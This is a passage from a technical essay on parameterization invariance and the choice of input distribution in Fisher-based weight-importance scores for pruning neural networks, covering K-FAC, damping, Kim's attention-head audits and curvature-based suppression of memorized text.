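*An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (Lebanon, 2012) extended the theorem to such tables ("Čencov" is another spelling of Chentsov). The metric must now be invariant under splitting inputs as well as outputs. For example, one might split each photograph into a weekday version and a weekend version when the day makes no difference to the answer. The resulting squared length is the sum of the squared Fisher lengths of all the rows, up to one constant factor. Every input gets the same weight because the metric must also be invariant under relabelling the inputs.

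Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, found a flaw in this extension. When Lebanon's maps split an input, they also divide its probabilities among the copies. Splitting a row with entries 0.7 and 0.3 evenly produces two rows with entries 0.35 and 0.15, so neither row sums to 1. Montúfar and colleagues instead used maps that copy the row unchanged, and proved three results.

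If every input must have the same number of copies, the only invariant metric is again the one with equal weights, now 1/k for each input, so it is a plain average over the inputs.

If some inputs may have more copies than others, no metric is invariant. When all rows in a table must have equal weight, let that weight be w₂ in a table with two rows and w₃ in a table with three. Adding a second copy of the first input turns the two-row table into a three-row table. A change to the first input then affects two rows, so invariance requires 2w₃ = w₂. A change to the second input still affects only one row, which requires w₃ = w₂, and no positive weights satisfy both equations.

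The third result attaches a probability distribution ρ to the inputs. When an input splits, its copies share its probability. If the metric is consistent under all such splits and varies continuously with ρ, it must be a constant times

the sum over inputs x of ρ(x) × the Fisher squared length of the change in row x

This is the metric given by the Fisher matrix F with q = ρ, where ρ can be any distribution that gives each input a positive probability. Montúfar and colleagues call the property covariance instead of invariance because the metric changes with ρ in a controlled way.

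The four-weight network shows the difference between the equal-weight metric and the one with ρ. Suppose the outputs are Gaussian again and the only inputs are a, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and b, with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. With equal weights on the inputs, the importance is 18 for the weights of unit 1 and 8 for those of unit 2. If someone lists b as three versions that differ in a detail the network ignores, equal weights on the four inputs give 9 and 12, which reverses the ranking. With ρ, the three versions share b's original probability of one half and the scores stay at 18 and 8, but this requires someone to have already decided how often b occurs.

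The uniqueness results therefore fix the Fisher metric on each input and the use of a weighted sum, and they leave the weights free. With k inputs, this means k − 1 free numbers, since the weights must add up to 1. Fisher importance is linear in them:

I_k = the average over x from q of I_k(x)

where I_k(x) is the importance of weight k on input x alone. One weight ranks at least as high as another under every q exactly when it is at least as important on every single input. If each of the two is more important on some input, one can put either weight first by choosing q. In the example, u1 and v1 are tied under every q, but the order of u1 and u2 is open.

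Equal weighting is rarely a sensible way to avoid the choice. For a language model, it would give every possible string of words the same weight, though almost all of them are gibberish. For continuous inputs, there is no single equal weighting. For example, if squares are equally likely to have any side length between 0 and 1 metre, half of them have an area below a quarter of a square metre, so their areas are not equally likely. Lebanon's proof covers only finite sets of inputs and outputs.

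Montúfar and colleagues recommend using the input distribution that the problem supplies, if there is one, and equal weights if the problem treats all inputs alike. They also analysed a system that learns to maximise its average reward, where input i occurs with probability p_i. Under a metric with weights ρ_i, the system learns on input i at a speed proportional to p_i/ρ_i, and in the long run the slowest input determines the overall rate. If the best action beats the next best by the same margin on every input, learning is fastest when ρ = p. This is a reason to match the metric's weights to the inputs that the system will meet, but it concerns the speed of learning, not the importance of the model's weights. The choice of inputs for ranking the model's weights depends on which behaviour someone wants to preserve.

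### An invariant without a metric

Some invariants do not come from a metric at all. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the complexity of a trained network by how much room there is around a minimum of its loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

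apart from a possible power of log ε. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of w1² + w2², the region within ε is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w1² w2⁴, the area shrinks only as ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. A bowl that curves upwards in all d directions has λ = d/2, and directions in which the loss stays flat lower the coefficient.

The exponent is invariant because a smooth, invertible change of the weights multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants near the minimum, which can change c but not the exponent. This argument covers changes of coordinates and rescaling symmetries, and it holds where the Fisher matrix is singular. In the four-weight network, the loss near a minimum depends only on the products u1v1 and u2v2, so λ = 1 instead of 4/2 = 2. For a handwritten-digit recognition network with 1.9 million weights,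 Lau and colleagues estimated a coefficient of about 1,000.

The coefficient describes a whole minimum, so it does not rank weights. In the example it is 1 for any positive m1 and m2. It still depends on the input distribution, and falls to 1/2 if x1 is never positive. It can also be computed for part of a network, and *From Global to Local* (2025) does this for single attention heads. But computing it for single weights does not rank them either. With the other weights fixed, the loss is a parabola near its minimum in each of the four weights, so λ = 1/2 for all of them.

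Estimating the coefficient makes the choice of coordinates matter again. Lau and colleagues add noise to gradient steps so that the weights move around the minimum, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A penalty on the Euclidean distance from the minimum keeps the weights close to it. To test invariance, they rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors covering eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same up to statistical error. However, they had set the step sizes for each layer by hand, using the known rescaling factor. Without this adjustment, the sampling would have needed impractically small steps. The test shows that the estimator can be invariant when someone knows how to compensate for the rescaling, but a person with an unfamiliar file of weights does not know how to do this.

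Later work adapts the step sizes using the gradients. *From Global to Local* reports that this gives more consistent estimates over a wider range of step sizes, and that it fails visibly when the steps are too large, whereas the plain method can return plausible but wrong values. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a similar method, with a penalty that still measures Euclidean distance. It also notes that one can estimate the coefficient with a different loss from the one used in training, so that networks trained under different settings can be compared by the same standard.

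## Whether practical Fisher estimates keep the invariance

Exact Fisher importance is invariant under rescaling, but nobody computes the full Fisher matrix of a large network. The matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 140 trillion entries for ResNet-18. Practical methods therefore approximate it, and an approximation can lose an invariance that the exact matrix has.

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. K-FAC approximates each layer's matrix by the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. Methods based on second derivatives of the loss often estimate them with random probes, and methods that invert the Fisher matrix usually add damping. The table shows how rescaling hidden units, or rotating the basis inside an attention head, affects each estimate when the network's function stays the same. "Length" means the squared length that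 the estimate gives to a change in the weights, after converting that change to the new parameterization.

| Estimate | Rescaling | Rotation in a head |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fisher matrix, length of a change | Same | Same |
| Squared weight times diagonal Fisher entry | Same | Differs |
| Diagonal Fisher entry without the squared weight | Differs | Differs |
| K-FAC, length of a change | Same | Same |
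| K-FAC, eigenvectors ranked by eigenvalue | Differs | Same |
| Squared weight times one-probe second derivative | Differs | Differs |
| Full matrix or K-FAC with damping, length of a change | Differs | Same |
| Squared weight times damped diagonal entry | Differs | Differs |

Rescaling changes Euclidean lengths, so it affects any estimate that relies on them, but it keeps each weight separate. Rotation mixes the weights, so it affects any score for a single weight even though it preserves Euclidean lengths.

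### The diagonal

A diagonal Fisher entry is an average of squared gradients, so one can estimate it by sampling inputs and drawing an output from the model for each. The rescaling factors cancel on each example, so the score is exactly invariant even with a single example, as long as the original and rescaled networks use the same one. The factors also cancel when the outputs come from recorded data, so the score is just as invariant with the empirical Fisher as with the true Fisher, although the empirical Fisher can be a poor guide to the damage.

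A rotation inside an attention head, by contrast, can change the Fisher importance of individual weights. Suppose the output is a single attention score, 3k₁ + k₂, where 3 and 1 are query weights and k₁ and k₂ are the coordinates of a key. Suppose also that the output has Gaussian noise of variance 1, that k₁² and k₂² both average 1, and that k₁k₂ averages 0. The two weights then have Fisher importance 9 and 1. Rotating queries and keys together by 45 degrees leaves the attention score unchanged, but the weights become 2.83 and −1.41, with importance 8 and 2. Another rotation gives weights of 3.16 and 0, with importance 10 and 0. Deleting the less important weight causes an average KL divergence of 0.5 in the original version, 1 after the first rotation and 0 after the second.

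Each of these scores correctly predicts the damage in its own version. They disagree because the deletions differ. The weight of −1.41 is a mixture of the original two weights. Better estimation cannot remove the disagreement, because no single weight in the rotated version corresponds to the original weight of 1.

Kim makes this precise for whole coordinates of a head, each consisting of a column of W_Q and the matching column of W_K. Each coordinate contributes one term to the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. A change of basis preserves these terms, up to their order, only if it just rescales and reorders the coordinates. Under any other change of basis, a term can have any size from the smallest non-zero singular value of the product upwards.

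For example, let W_Q and W_K both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix. Deleting the first coordinate changes the product by a matrix of norm 1. A W_Q with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and a W_K with rows (1, 0) and (−10, 1) give the same product, but deleting their first coordinate changes it by a matrix of norm 10.05. Kim observed a milder form of this in the final layers of seven text classifiers, after writing each layer as a product of two matrices. Changing the basis did not change the predictions, but it changed the average measured effect of deleting a coordinate by −9% to +53%.

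### K-FAC

Let a be the vector of inputs to a layer with weight matrix W, and let δ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs, before any ReLU. The gradient for the weight W_ij is then δ_i a_j. An entry of the layer's Fisher matrix pairs two weights, W_ij and W_kl, and equals the average of δ_i δ_k a_j a_l. K-FAC replaces this average with a product of two averages:

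average of δ_i δ_k a_j a_l ≈ G_ik × A_jl

where G is the average of δδᵀ and A is the average of aaᵀ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, list its uses as training, tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, pruning, and merging models.

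Under K-FAC, a change E to the matrix W has squared length

trace(G E A Eᵀ)

Suppose we rewrite the network so that the layer receives Ta instead of a and produces its old output multiplied by S, where T and S are invertible matrices. Rescaling units gives diagonal T and S, and changing the basis in an attention head gives more general ones. The change E becomes S E T⁻¹, A becomes T A Tᵀ, and G becomes S⁻ᵀ G S⁻¹. T and S cancel in the formula, so the length stays the same. K-FAC therefore keeps an invariance that single-weight scores lose, because it can measure a change to a whole matrix in any basis.

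But K-FAC can give the same wrong importance before and after rescaling. If x1 in the four-weight network is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the true importance of u1 is 3.6. K-FAC averages x1² over all inputs, which gives 0.1, and separately averages the squared gradient at unit 1, which gives 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. Multiplying both by u1² = 4 gives 0.36, a tenth of the true value. The estimate is too low because the unit passes a gradient on exactly the inputs where x1 is not zero, and K-FAC treats the two as unrelated. K-FAC gives the correct 3.6 for v1, so its estimates for the unit's two weights differ when they should be equal. Rescaling unit 1 by 1/4 leaves the estimates at 0.36 and 3.6.

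Some methods use the eigenvectors of K-FAC's factors instead of the lengths, and keep or remove directions in order of their eigenvalues. Suppose a layer's input covariance A has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. Multiplying the first input by 10 and dividing the weights that receive it by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the covariance now has rows (100, 5) and (5, 1), with eigenvalues of about 100.25 and 0.75.

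A change of (1, 1) to the weights of one output unit becomes (0.1, 1) in the new version. Its squared length, leaving out the constant factor from G, is 3 in both:

1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 3

0.1² × 100 + 2 × 0.1 × 5 + 1 = 3

The eigenvectors do not carry over in this way. Before the rescaling, the leading eigenvector involved both inputs equally. Afterwards it is about (1, 0.05), which corresponds to (1, 0.005) in the original weights, so it consists almost entirely of the first input. If we had multiplied the second input by 10 instead, it would have consisted almost entirely of the second.

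K-FAC's eigenvectors can change when the network is rescaled because they depend on Euclidean length. The leading eigenvector, for example, has the greatest K-FAC length among directions of equal Euclidean length. Methods that rank eigenvectors by eigenvalue therefore depend on how the network is parameterized, including one that tries to separate memorized text from more general abilities in language models. Balancing the network first would give all its rescaled versions the same eigenvectors, but the result would then depend on the balancing rule.

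### One random probe

Computing second derivatives of the loss exactly is more expensive than squaring gradients, so practical versions of the loss-sensitivity score often estimate them. One draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes the product Hv with the matrix H of second derivatives, and multiplies the i-th entry of the result by v_i. This gives

H_ii + the sum over j ≠ i of H_ij v_i v_j

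The unwanted terms average to zero over many draws, but Gonon and colleagues used a single draw when they timed the method. They showed that the score from one draw is not invariant.

A rescaling that multiplies each weight i by D_i divides H_ij by D_i D_j and multiplies the squared weight by D_i². For the wanted term H_ii the factors cancel, but each unwanted term is left with

D_i² / (D_i D_j) = D_i / D_j

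This differs from 1 whenever weights i and j have different factors. The score would stay invariant only if the unwanted terms happened to cancel, and Gonon and colleagues report that this never occurred in their experiments.

In the four-weight network with m1 = 1 and data that match the model's predictions, u1 and v1 both have an exact loss-sensitivity score of 18. A single probe gives one of two values for each, depending on whether the two weights drew the same sign:

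| | Same sign | Opposite signs | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 = 2 | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| v1 = 3 | 45 | −9 | 18 |
| u1 = 0.5, after rescaling | 18.75 | 17.25 | 18 |
| v1 = 12, after rescaling | 450 | −414 | 18 |

The average is correct in every row, so using more probes reduces the error. But the rescaling makes the error for v1 16 times larger, and the number of probes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that error. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the score takes 225 probes before the rescaling and 57,600 after it.

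Rescaling doesn't change the relative sampling error in the diagonal Fisher score. The error comes from the choice of examples, and rescaling multiplies a weight's gradient by the same factor on all of them. This gives the Fisher score a practical advantage over the loss-sensitivity score, even in networks where the exact versions rank weights identically.

### Damping

Adding a constant λ to a Fisher entry adds λw² to the weight's importance. The damped score therefore mixes Fisher importance with squared magnitude, and if λ is large enough, the score ranks weights by magnitude. Measures that divide by F, such as the flatness measure of Ahmed and colleagues, need damping, but Fisher importance does not.

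In their experiments that measure is

the sum over weights of H_ii / (F_ii + λ)

with random probes supplying H_ii. Ahmed and colleagues rescaled the layers of a network without changing its function. The plain sum of the H_ii rose dramatically, while their measure was much more stable but still drifted. They blame the empirical Fisher: rescaling changes the gradients, so the Fisher entries estimated at the new weights are different, and the cancellation in their proof fails.

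The algebra does not support this explanation. The cancellation works because the change in the gradients divides F_ii by D_i², just as the rescaling divides H_ii by D_i². This holds for both the empirical Fisher and the real one. Ahmed and colleagues draw the outputs from the model, so what they call the empirical Fisher is a sampled estimate of the real one. Without damping and probe noise, their diagonal measure would be exactly invariant under rescaling.

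With damping, each term becomes

(H_ii / D_i²) / (F_ii / D_i² + λ) = H_ii / (F_ii + D_i² λ)

Suppose H_ii and F_ii are both 0.001 and λ is 0.002. The undamped term is 1 however the weight is scaled, while the damped term starts at 0.33. Dividing the weight by 10 raises the plain second derivative H_ii a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, but raises the damped term only about threefold, to 0.98. This resembles the pattern that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

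Judging from their published numbers, they seem to have used damping this large. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, their measure is about 500 times the plain sum of second derivatives wherever they report both, for every optimizer, batch size and stage of training. On CIFAR-10 the ratio varies between about 190 and 485. A constant of about 0.002 in the denominators would explain both results, because the ratio would be near 500 when the Fisher entries are negligible and lower when they are not. The damping of 10⁻⁶ that they give for a separate test of gradient noise is far too small to have this effect. If the constant was about 0.002, their measure on MNIST was essentially the Euclidean sharpness they wanted to replace, multiplied by 500.

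Probe noise also breaks the invariance, through the same D_i/D_j factors. Under a rescaling of whole layers, these factors cancel between weights in the same layer but not between weights in different layers. The noise averages to zero, whereas damping shifts every term of a layer in the same direction, so damping is the more likely cause of a steady drift.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that exact invariance would require K-FAC. For changes of basis a structured estimate like K-FAC does help, but for rescaling the diagonal is enough, and damping would spoil K-FAC as well. A simpler repair is to multiply both second derivatives and Fisher entries by the squared weight before adding the constant:

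w_i² H_ii / (w_i² F_ii + λ)

Both products are invariant, so λ now has the same effect in every rescaled version.

### How much pruning decisions change

Broken invariance matters in practice only if it changes which parts of a network people remove. Kim's audit tests this by reparameterizing a trained model without changing the function it computes, checking that the two versions' predictions agree, and comparing their scores and pruning decisions.

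The main target is the raw gradient norm. For one attention head, let a and b be the squared norms of the loss gradient for two paired matrices, such as W_Q and W_K. Dividing the first matrix by c and multiplying the second by c changes the head's squared score from a + b to

ac² + b/c²

The smallest possible value is 2√(ab), and there is no upper limit, so we can give a head any score above its minimum by choosing c. To get a desired ranking, we pick scores above all the heads' minimums, in the desired order, and solve for each head's c. This proves the theorem that any ranking is attainable, provided that no gradient is zero and each head can be rescaled independently. The argument also covers the sum of a head's diagonal Fisher entries, since those entries transform in the same way.

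Kim applied the construction to DistilBERT, a small language model, and exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer. The scale factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53, and no prediction changed.

Kim's broader tests used factors that were not chosen to produce a particular ranking. In 66 audits of single attention layers in text classifiers, Kim applied fixed factors from 0.125 to 10 to the heads and compared the top three heads before and after. The median overlap was one head in three, barely better than the average of one in four expected from picking three of 12 heads at random. The median was the same for an image classifier and two sizes of GPT-2.

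Different rankings did not always lead to very different results. In the original version of GPT-2-medium, removing the three lowest-ranked heads from one layer raised the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 46.75 to 46.92. In the rescaled version, three other heads ranked lowest, and removing them raised it to 50.09. Among the text classifiers, the ELECTRA model described earlier was the extreme case. Pruning by the gradient ranking removed every head in the final layer of the published version and reduced it to guessing. The rescaled version kept two of those heads and scored close to the original 95.18%. The published weights therefore did not give a better ranking, and the rescaling improved it only by luck.

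Kim tested several replacements. One removes each head separately and measures the change in the outputs, which requires a run of the model for every head. Another multiplies the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient, so the scale cancels. A third balances the paired matrices before computing gradients. Each selected the same top heads in both versions in all 66 audits. None of them makes single coordinates comparable after a general change of basis. Kim also scores the whole product of two matrices, which avoids that problem only because it does not rank coordinates.

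Kim's test of diagonal Fisher scores was narrower, covering the value and output matrices in one layer of RoBERTa, another language model. Its score divides the squared gradient of the average loss by the damped Fisher entry, whereas Fisher importance multiplies the squared weight by that entry. The test is therefore evidence about whether scale factors cancel, not about which heads matter. With the raw gradient norm, the two versions of the model shared one of their top three heads, and their rankings were negatively correlated. With the Fisher-based score, they shared all three, the rank correlation was 0.965, and the average score changed by about 2%.

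Kim used the empirical Fisher, so this result fits the conclusion that using recorded outputs does not break the invariance. The remaining difference is consistent with damping. In Kim's formula, rescaling by c changes the denominator to F_ii + c²λ, so the score is exactly invariant only when the damping term λ is zero.

Most of these tests rescaled the models much more than training does. In the eight public checkpoints mentioned earlier, the norms of paired matrices never differed by more than a factor of 1.43. Three epochs of fine-tuning DistilBERT with AdamW left its median and largest imbalances unchanged to three decimal places. Kim's mildest range of factors, from 0.5 to 2, is closest to this variation but still wider. Rescaling within that range still changed accuracy after pruning by 17.9 percentage points on a paraphrase-detection task, though by less than one point on film reviews.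 For models straight from training, like these eight, scale is probably a small source of error in the ranking, but the risk is greater for a model that a compression tool has already rewritten.

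## Which inputs the importance is averaged over

An estimate that is exactly invariant under reparameterization can still rank the same weights differently when averaged over different inputs. This is the main objection to Fisher importance. How serious it is depends on how much the scores can change with q, and on whether any choice of q is less arbitrary than the others.

### How far the scores can move

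Fisher importance is an average over inputs, so it mixes in the same proportions as the inputs. If 30% of q is code and 70% is prose, then for every weight

importance under q = 0.3 × importance on code + 0.7 × importance on prose

Someone can therefore publish the two scores separately and let users choose the proportions later. Some pruning tools for language models already rely on this. Wanda, a popular one, multiplies a weight's magnitude by the norm of the signals it receives on a small sample of text, the calibration set. The square of that score is the squared weight times a sum over tokens (words or pieces of words). *OBC-Prune* (2026) multiplies each term of the sum by its own factor, so that some tokens count more than others. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) defines activation statistics separately for each domain, such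 as prose, code and mathematics, before combining them.

Importance scores can be averaged across domains, but a list of the weights that survive in each domain is not enough to work out which would survive for a mixture. Suppose weights A, B and C have importance 10, 0 and 6 on code, and 0, 10 and 6 on prose. If only one weight can be kept, it is A for code and B for prose. For an even mixture the averages are 5, 5 and 6, so the weight to keep is C, which survives in neither domain alone.

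K-FAC does not mix linearly either, because it multiplies two separate averages. In the earlier example where x1 is active on a tenth of the inputs, K-FAC gives u1 an importance of 36 on those inputs alone and 0 on the rest. The weighted average of these is 3.6, which is correct, but K-FAC gives 0.36 when computed on all inputs at once. If only a fraction s of the inputs use a direction, averaging over all inputs multiplies its curvature by s in the Fisher matrix, but can multiply it by s² in K-FAC.

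There is a simple limit on how much the exact scores can change. Suppose a new distribution p gives every input between a and b times the probability that q gives it. No input contributes a negative amount to a weight's importance, so

a × importance under q ≤ importance under p ≤ b × importance under q

For example, suppose the share of code rises from 5% to 20%, with the mix inside each group unchanged. Each piece of code becomes 4 times as likely and everything else 0.842 times as likely. One weight can overtake another only if their importances were within a factor of 4/0.842 = 4.75 before the change. The importance of a weight that matters only for code rises by exactly this factor relative to that of a weight that matters only for prose, so a tighter limit would require knowing more about the weights.

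The limit is useful for changing the proportions of known groups, but not for replacing one corpus with another. If each successive token is 1.1 times as likely in one corpus as in the other, a passage of 2,048 tokens is nearly 10⁸⁵ times as likely. If a passage occurs in only one of them, the ratio of its probabilities has no limit.

Two distributions that give positive probability to the same inputs also give exactly zero importance to the same weights, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. This helps less in practice, since pruning tools average over a sample rather than the whole distribution. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration sets of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens each. If a mechanism operates on one token in a million, independently each time, about 77%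 of such samples will miss it, and the weights that serve only this mechanism will appear to have no importance.

### Looking for a neutral distribution

The choice of input distribution would not be arbitrary if some distribution were neutral. Even a uniform distribution isn't neutral, because whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates used to record the inputs. For example, a distribution that is uniform over the side lengths of squares is not uniform over their areas. Defenders of Fisher importance likewise object that raw weight magnitude depends on the choice of coordinates.

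Suppose that in the four-weight network x1 is the brightness of a lamp, between 0 and 1, and x2 is a switch that is either 0 or 1. If all brightness values are equally likely, x1² averages 1/3, and the weights of unit 1 have importance 36/3 = 12. If the switch is on half the time, the weights of unit 2 have importance 16/2 = 8. Now suppose the data files store the square root of the brightness, roughly as many image formats do, and the software squares it before the network receives it. If all stored values are equally likely instead, x1² averages 1/5, and the importance of unit 1 falls to 36/5 = 7.2, which reverses the ranking.

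Text has no continuous coordinates, but a similar problem arises because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. If each token sequence gets equal weight, a text is counted once for every way of splitting it, instead of only once as it would be if each text got equal weight. This is the problem of copied inputs that Montúfar and colleagues identified.

One way to define the distribution without coordinates is to weight each region of the input space by how much the network's outputs vary across it, but this fails for most classifiers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, while a classifier with 1,000 classes has only 999 independent output probabilities. Most small changes to the photograph therefore leave the outputs the same, to first order, so every region has zero volume under this weighting.

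Language models offer a better candidate, the text that the model itself writes. A language model assigns a probability to every text of a given length, as well as to every next token. Let g_t be the gradient of the log-probability of token t, given the tokens before it. The gradient for the whole text is the sum of these. Whatever came before, g_t averages to zero, so the products of gradients at different positions also average to zero. This leaves

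Fisher matrix for whole texts = the sum over positions t of the average of g_t g_tᵀ

with all tokens drawn from the model. Apart from the number of positions, this is the ordinary Fisher matrix with the model's own text as q. Since the texts have a single probability distribution, Chentsov's theorem covers all of it and leaves no input weights to choose.

That answers the objection that the choice of inputs is arbitrary, but only when the question is which weights matter for text the model generates unprompted. Users supply prompts, and the model may rarely generate text like those prompts on its own. The approach is also unavailable for an image classifier, which doesn't define a distribution over its inputs.

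Pruning researchers have tried self-generated text, though usually not in this pure form. Xu and colleagues prompt the model separately for general text, commonsense, code and mathematics, take equal amounts of each, and keep only passages whose perplexity is within a preset range. The prompts and ranges are again choices about q.

### The questions that different choices answer

For most networks, then, we have to choose q to suit a purpose. The four-weight network illustrates the main options. Let x2 be 1 on every input, and let x1 be 1 on 10% of the training data, 60% of user inputs, and none of the inputs for one particular task.

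| Inputs | Question | Importance, unit 1 | Importance, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which weights does the network use on the data it learned from? | 3.6 | 16 |
| Deployment data | Which weights matter for the people who use it? | 21.6 | 16 |
| One task | Which weights does this task need? | 0 | 16 |
| Worst case | Which weights could matter on some allowed input? | 36 | 16 |
| Each input separately | Which weights matter for this output? | 36 or 0 | 16 |

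Developers usually average importance over training data because they have it. Someone pruning a model for users would rather use deployment data, but none exists before release.

Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for teaching a network a new task without erasing an old one, computes each weight's Fisher entry on the old task's data. It penalises moving a weight in proportion to this entry times the squared distance moved. The squared distance replaces the squared weight in Fisher importance because the weight moves to a new value rather than to zero. A neutral q would be unsuitable here because the aim is to protect one particular task.

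Worst-case importance depends heavily on which inputs are allowed, but not on their probabilities, so recording or counting the inputs differently does not change it. If x1 and x2 are unbounded, the worst-case importance of all four weights is infinite. In any large set, a few strange inputs can decide the ranking.

Xu and colleagues compared 15 sources of calibration text and recommend equal amounts of four kinds, which is something between an average and a worst case. This mix treats the four kinds as equally important, whatever their share of actual use.

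### How much pruning masks change with the data

A pruning mask records which parts of a network survive. Researchers often compare two masks by their Jaccard similarity, the number of parts that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Identical masks score 1, but unrelated masks do not score 0. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the expected similarity of two random masks that each remove a fraction s:

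(1 − s) / (1 + s)

This is 0.026 when the masks remove 95% of the parts and 0.33 when they remove half.

*Task-Aware Spectral Pruning* (2026) ranked 7,360 modules of the language model Llama-3-70B by the predicted damage from removing each one, separately for five families of tasks. The masks had a similarity of 0.78 between reasoning and code and 0.81 between generation and translation, but only 0.24 between reasoning and generation.

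A second test varied the mask for a single task by changing tied scores and the last 5% of selections. The resulting 10 to 18 masks performed almost equally well and had similarities of 0.78 to 0.84. The reasoning and code masks therefore differ about as much as two equally good masks for one task. The similarity of 0.24 between the reasoning and generation masks is much lower. The masks keep about 57% of the model's computation, and if they also keep about 57% of the modules, two random masks would have a similarity of about 0.40. Reasoning and generation would then share fewer modules than expected by chance.

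*Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) compared masks that removed half of the individual weights in LLaMA2-7B for general text, healthcare or law. It counted the positions in each weight matrix that two masks both kept. Identical masks would share 50% of positions and random ones 25%. The lowest overlap was about 35%, which means that about 70% of the weights kept for one domain were also kept for the other. The masks differed more in the attention matrices than in the feed-forward ones.

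Other measurements suggest that the overlap is larger when the data are more closely related. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) trained a predictor to select parameters for each input. The selections were very similar in the first layer but differed by domain in later ones, where computer science questions shared many more parameters with coding tasks than with other subjects. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) pruned models made of many subnetworks, called experts, and the experts kept for four languages overlapped far more than expected by chance. In all three models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the weights pruned for three datasets that induce harmful behaviour overlapped more with one another than with the weights pruned for trivia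 questions.

Some of this overlap may have little to do with the data, because a score like Wanda's multiplies a data-dependent factor by the squared weight, which is the same for every calibration set. Pruning can therefore keep large weights in every domain even if the domains use different mechanisms. Accuracy after pruning can also depend on more than the ranking. SparseGPT, for example, uses the calibration set both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the remaining ones.

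### Why memorized text ranks low

Averaging importance over broad training data can give a low rank to directions that are essential for a few inputs. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to suppress memorized text in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data.

They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and computed K-FAC's two covariance matrices for its feed-forward layers, sampling outputs from the model's own predictions. Pairing an eigenvector of one matrix with an eigenvector of the other gives a direction in the layer's weight space, and the curvature along it is the product of the two eigenvalues. They rewrote the weights in terms of these directions, kept the highest-curvature directions that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The final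 edit changed two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

The edited model kept the following share of its original performance:

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84.

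This result seems to conflict with earlier studies, which found that memorized examples have unusually high curvature. Merullo and colleagues explain that the sharp directions differ from one example to the next. A mechanism that many inputs share adds to the same direction each time. They write that the sharp directions of single examples largely cancel in the average, but "dilution" is more accurate because no input contributes negative curvature to a Fisher matrix. A direction with curvature 1,000 on one input in a million and zero on the rest averages 0.001, while a direction with curvature 1 on every input averages 1. K-FAC's s² effect can reduce the 0.001 further, to 10⁻⁹.

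The measurements fit this account. At the input to layer 22's feed-forward block, the lower half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. After the edit, scores for the most common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, but the score for one of the rarest, a company's chief executive, fell by 78%.

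Arithmetic is harder to explain. On one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorized sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few texts use. In either case, the directions that arithmetic depends on rank low because such calculations are rare in q. Averaging over arithmetic problems alone would rank those directions higher.

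One reason for caution about the role of the average is that a method using no data, which removed the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, did about as well as the K-FAC edit on the 7B model after its own search for the best settings. It cut exact recitation of training text to 3.0%, compared with 3.4% for K-FAC, and recitation of famous quotations to 17.5%, compared with 16.1%. Singular values measure Euclidean size, so this method is close to pruning by magnitude in a rotated basis. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in a 1B model, where it cut recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the data-free method. It also did better in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, restoring the correct answer for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9%.

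The edit also ranks directions by curvature alone, so the result depends on scale, as does any ranking of K-FAC's eigenvectors by eigenvalue. An estimate of the damage would need to include the square of the weight matrix's component along each direction as well.

### Importance on one input at a time

Importance can also be measured separately on each input, without averaging. Bushnaq and colleagues do this with parameter decomposition. They divided the 24 weight matrices of their model into 38,912 pieces, each the product of a column vector and a row vector, and about 10,000 of these ended up in use. A second network predicts the causal importance of each piece at every token, as a number g between 0 and 1.

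During training, they multiply each piece by a factor between its g and 1 and penalise the KL divergence between the original and the new outputs, so that pieces with g = 0 can be removed in any combination. A further penalty pushes g towards zero. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used random factors, and the newer method also uses factors chosen to change the outputs as much as possible. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token, about 2% of those in use.

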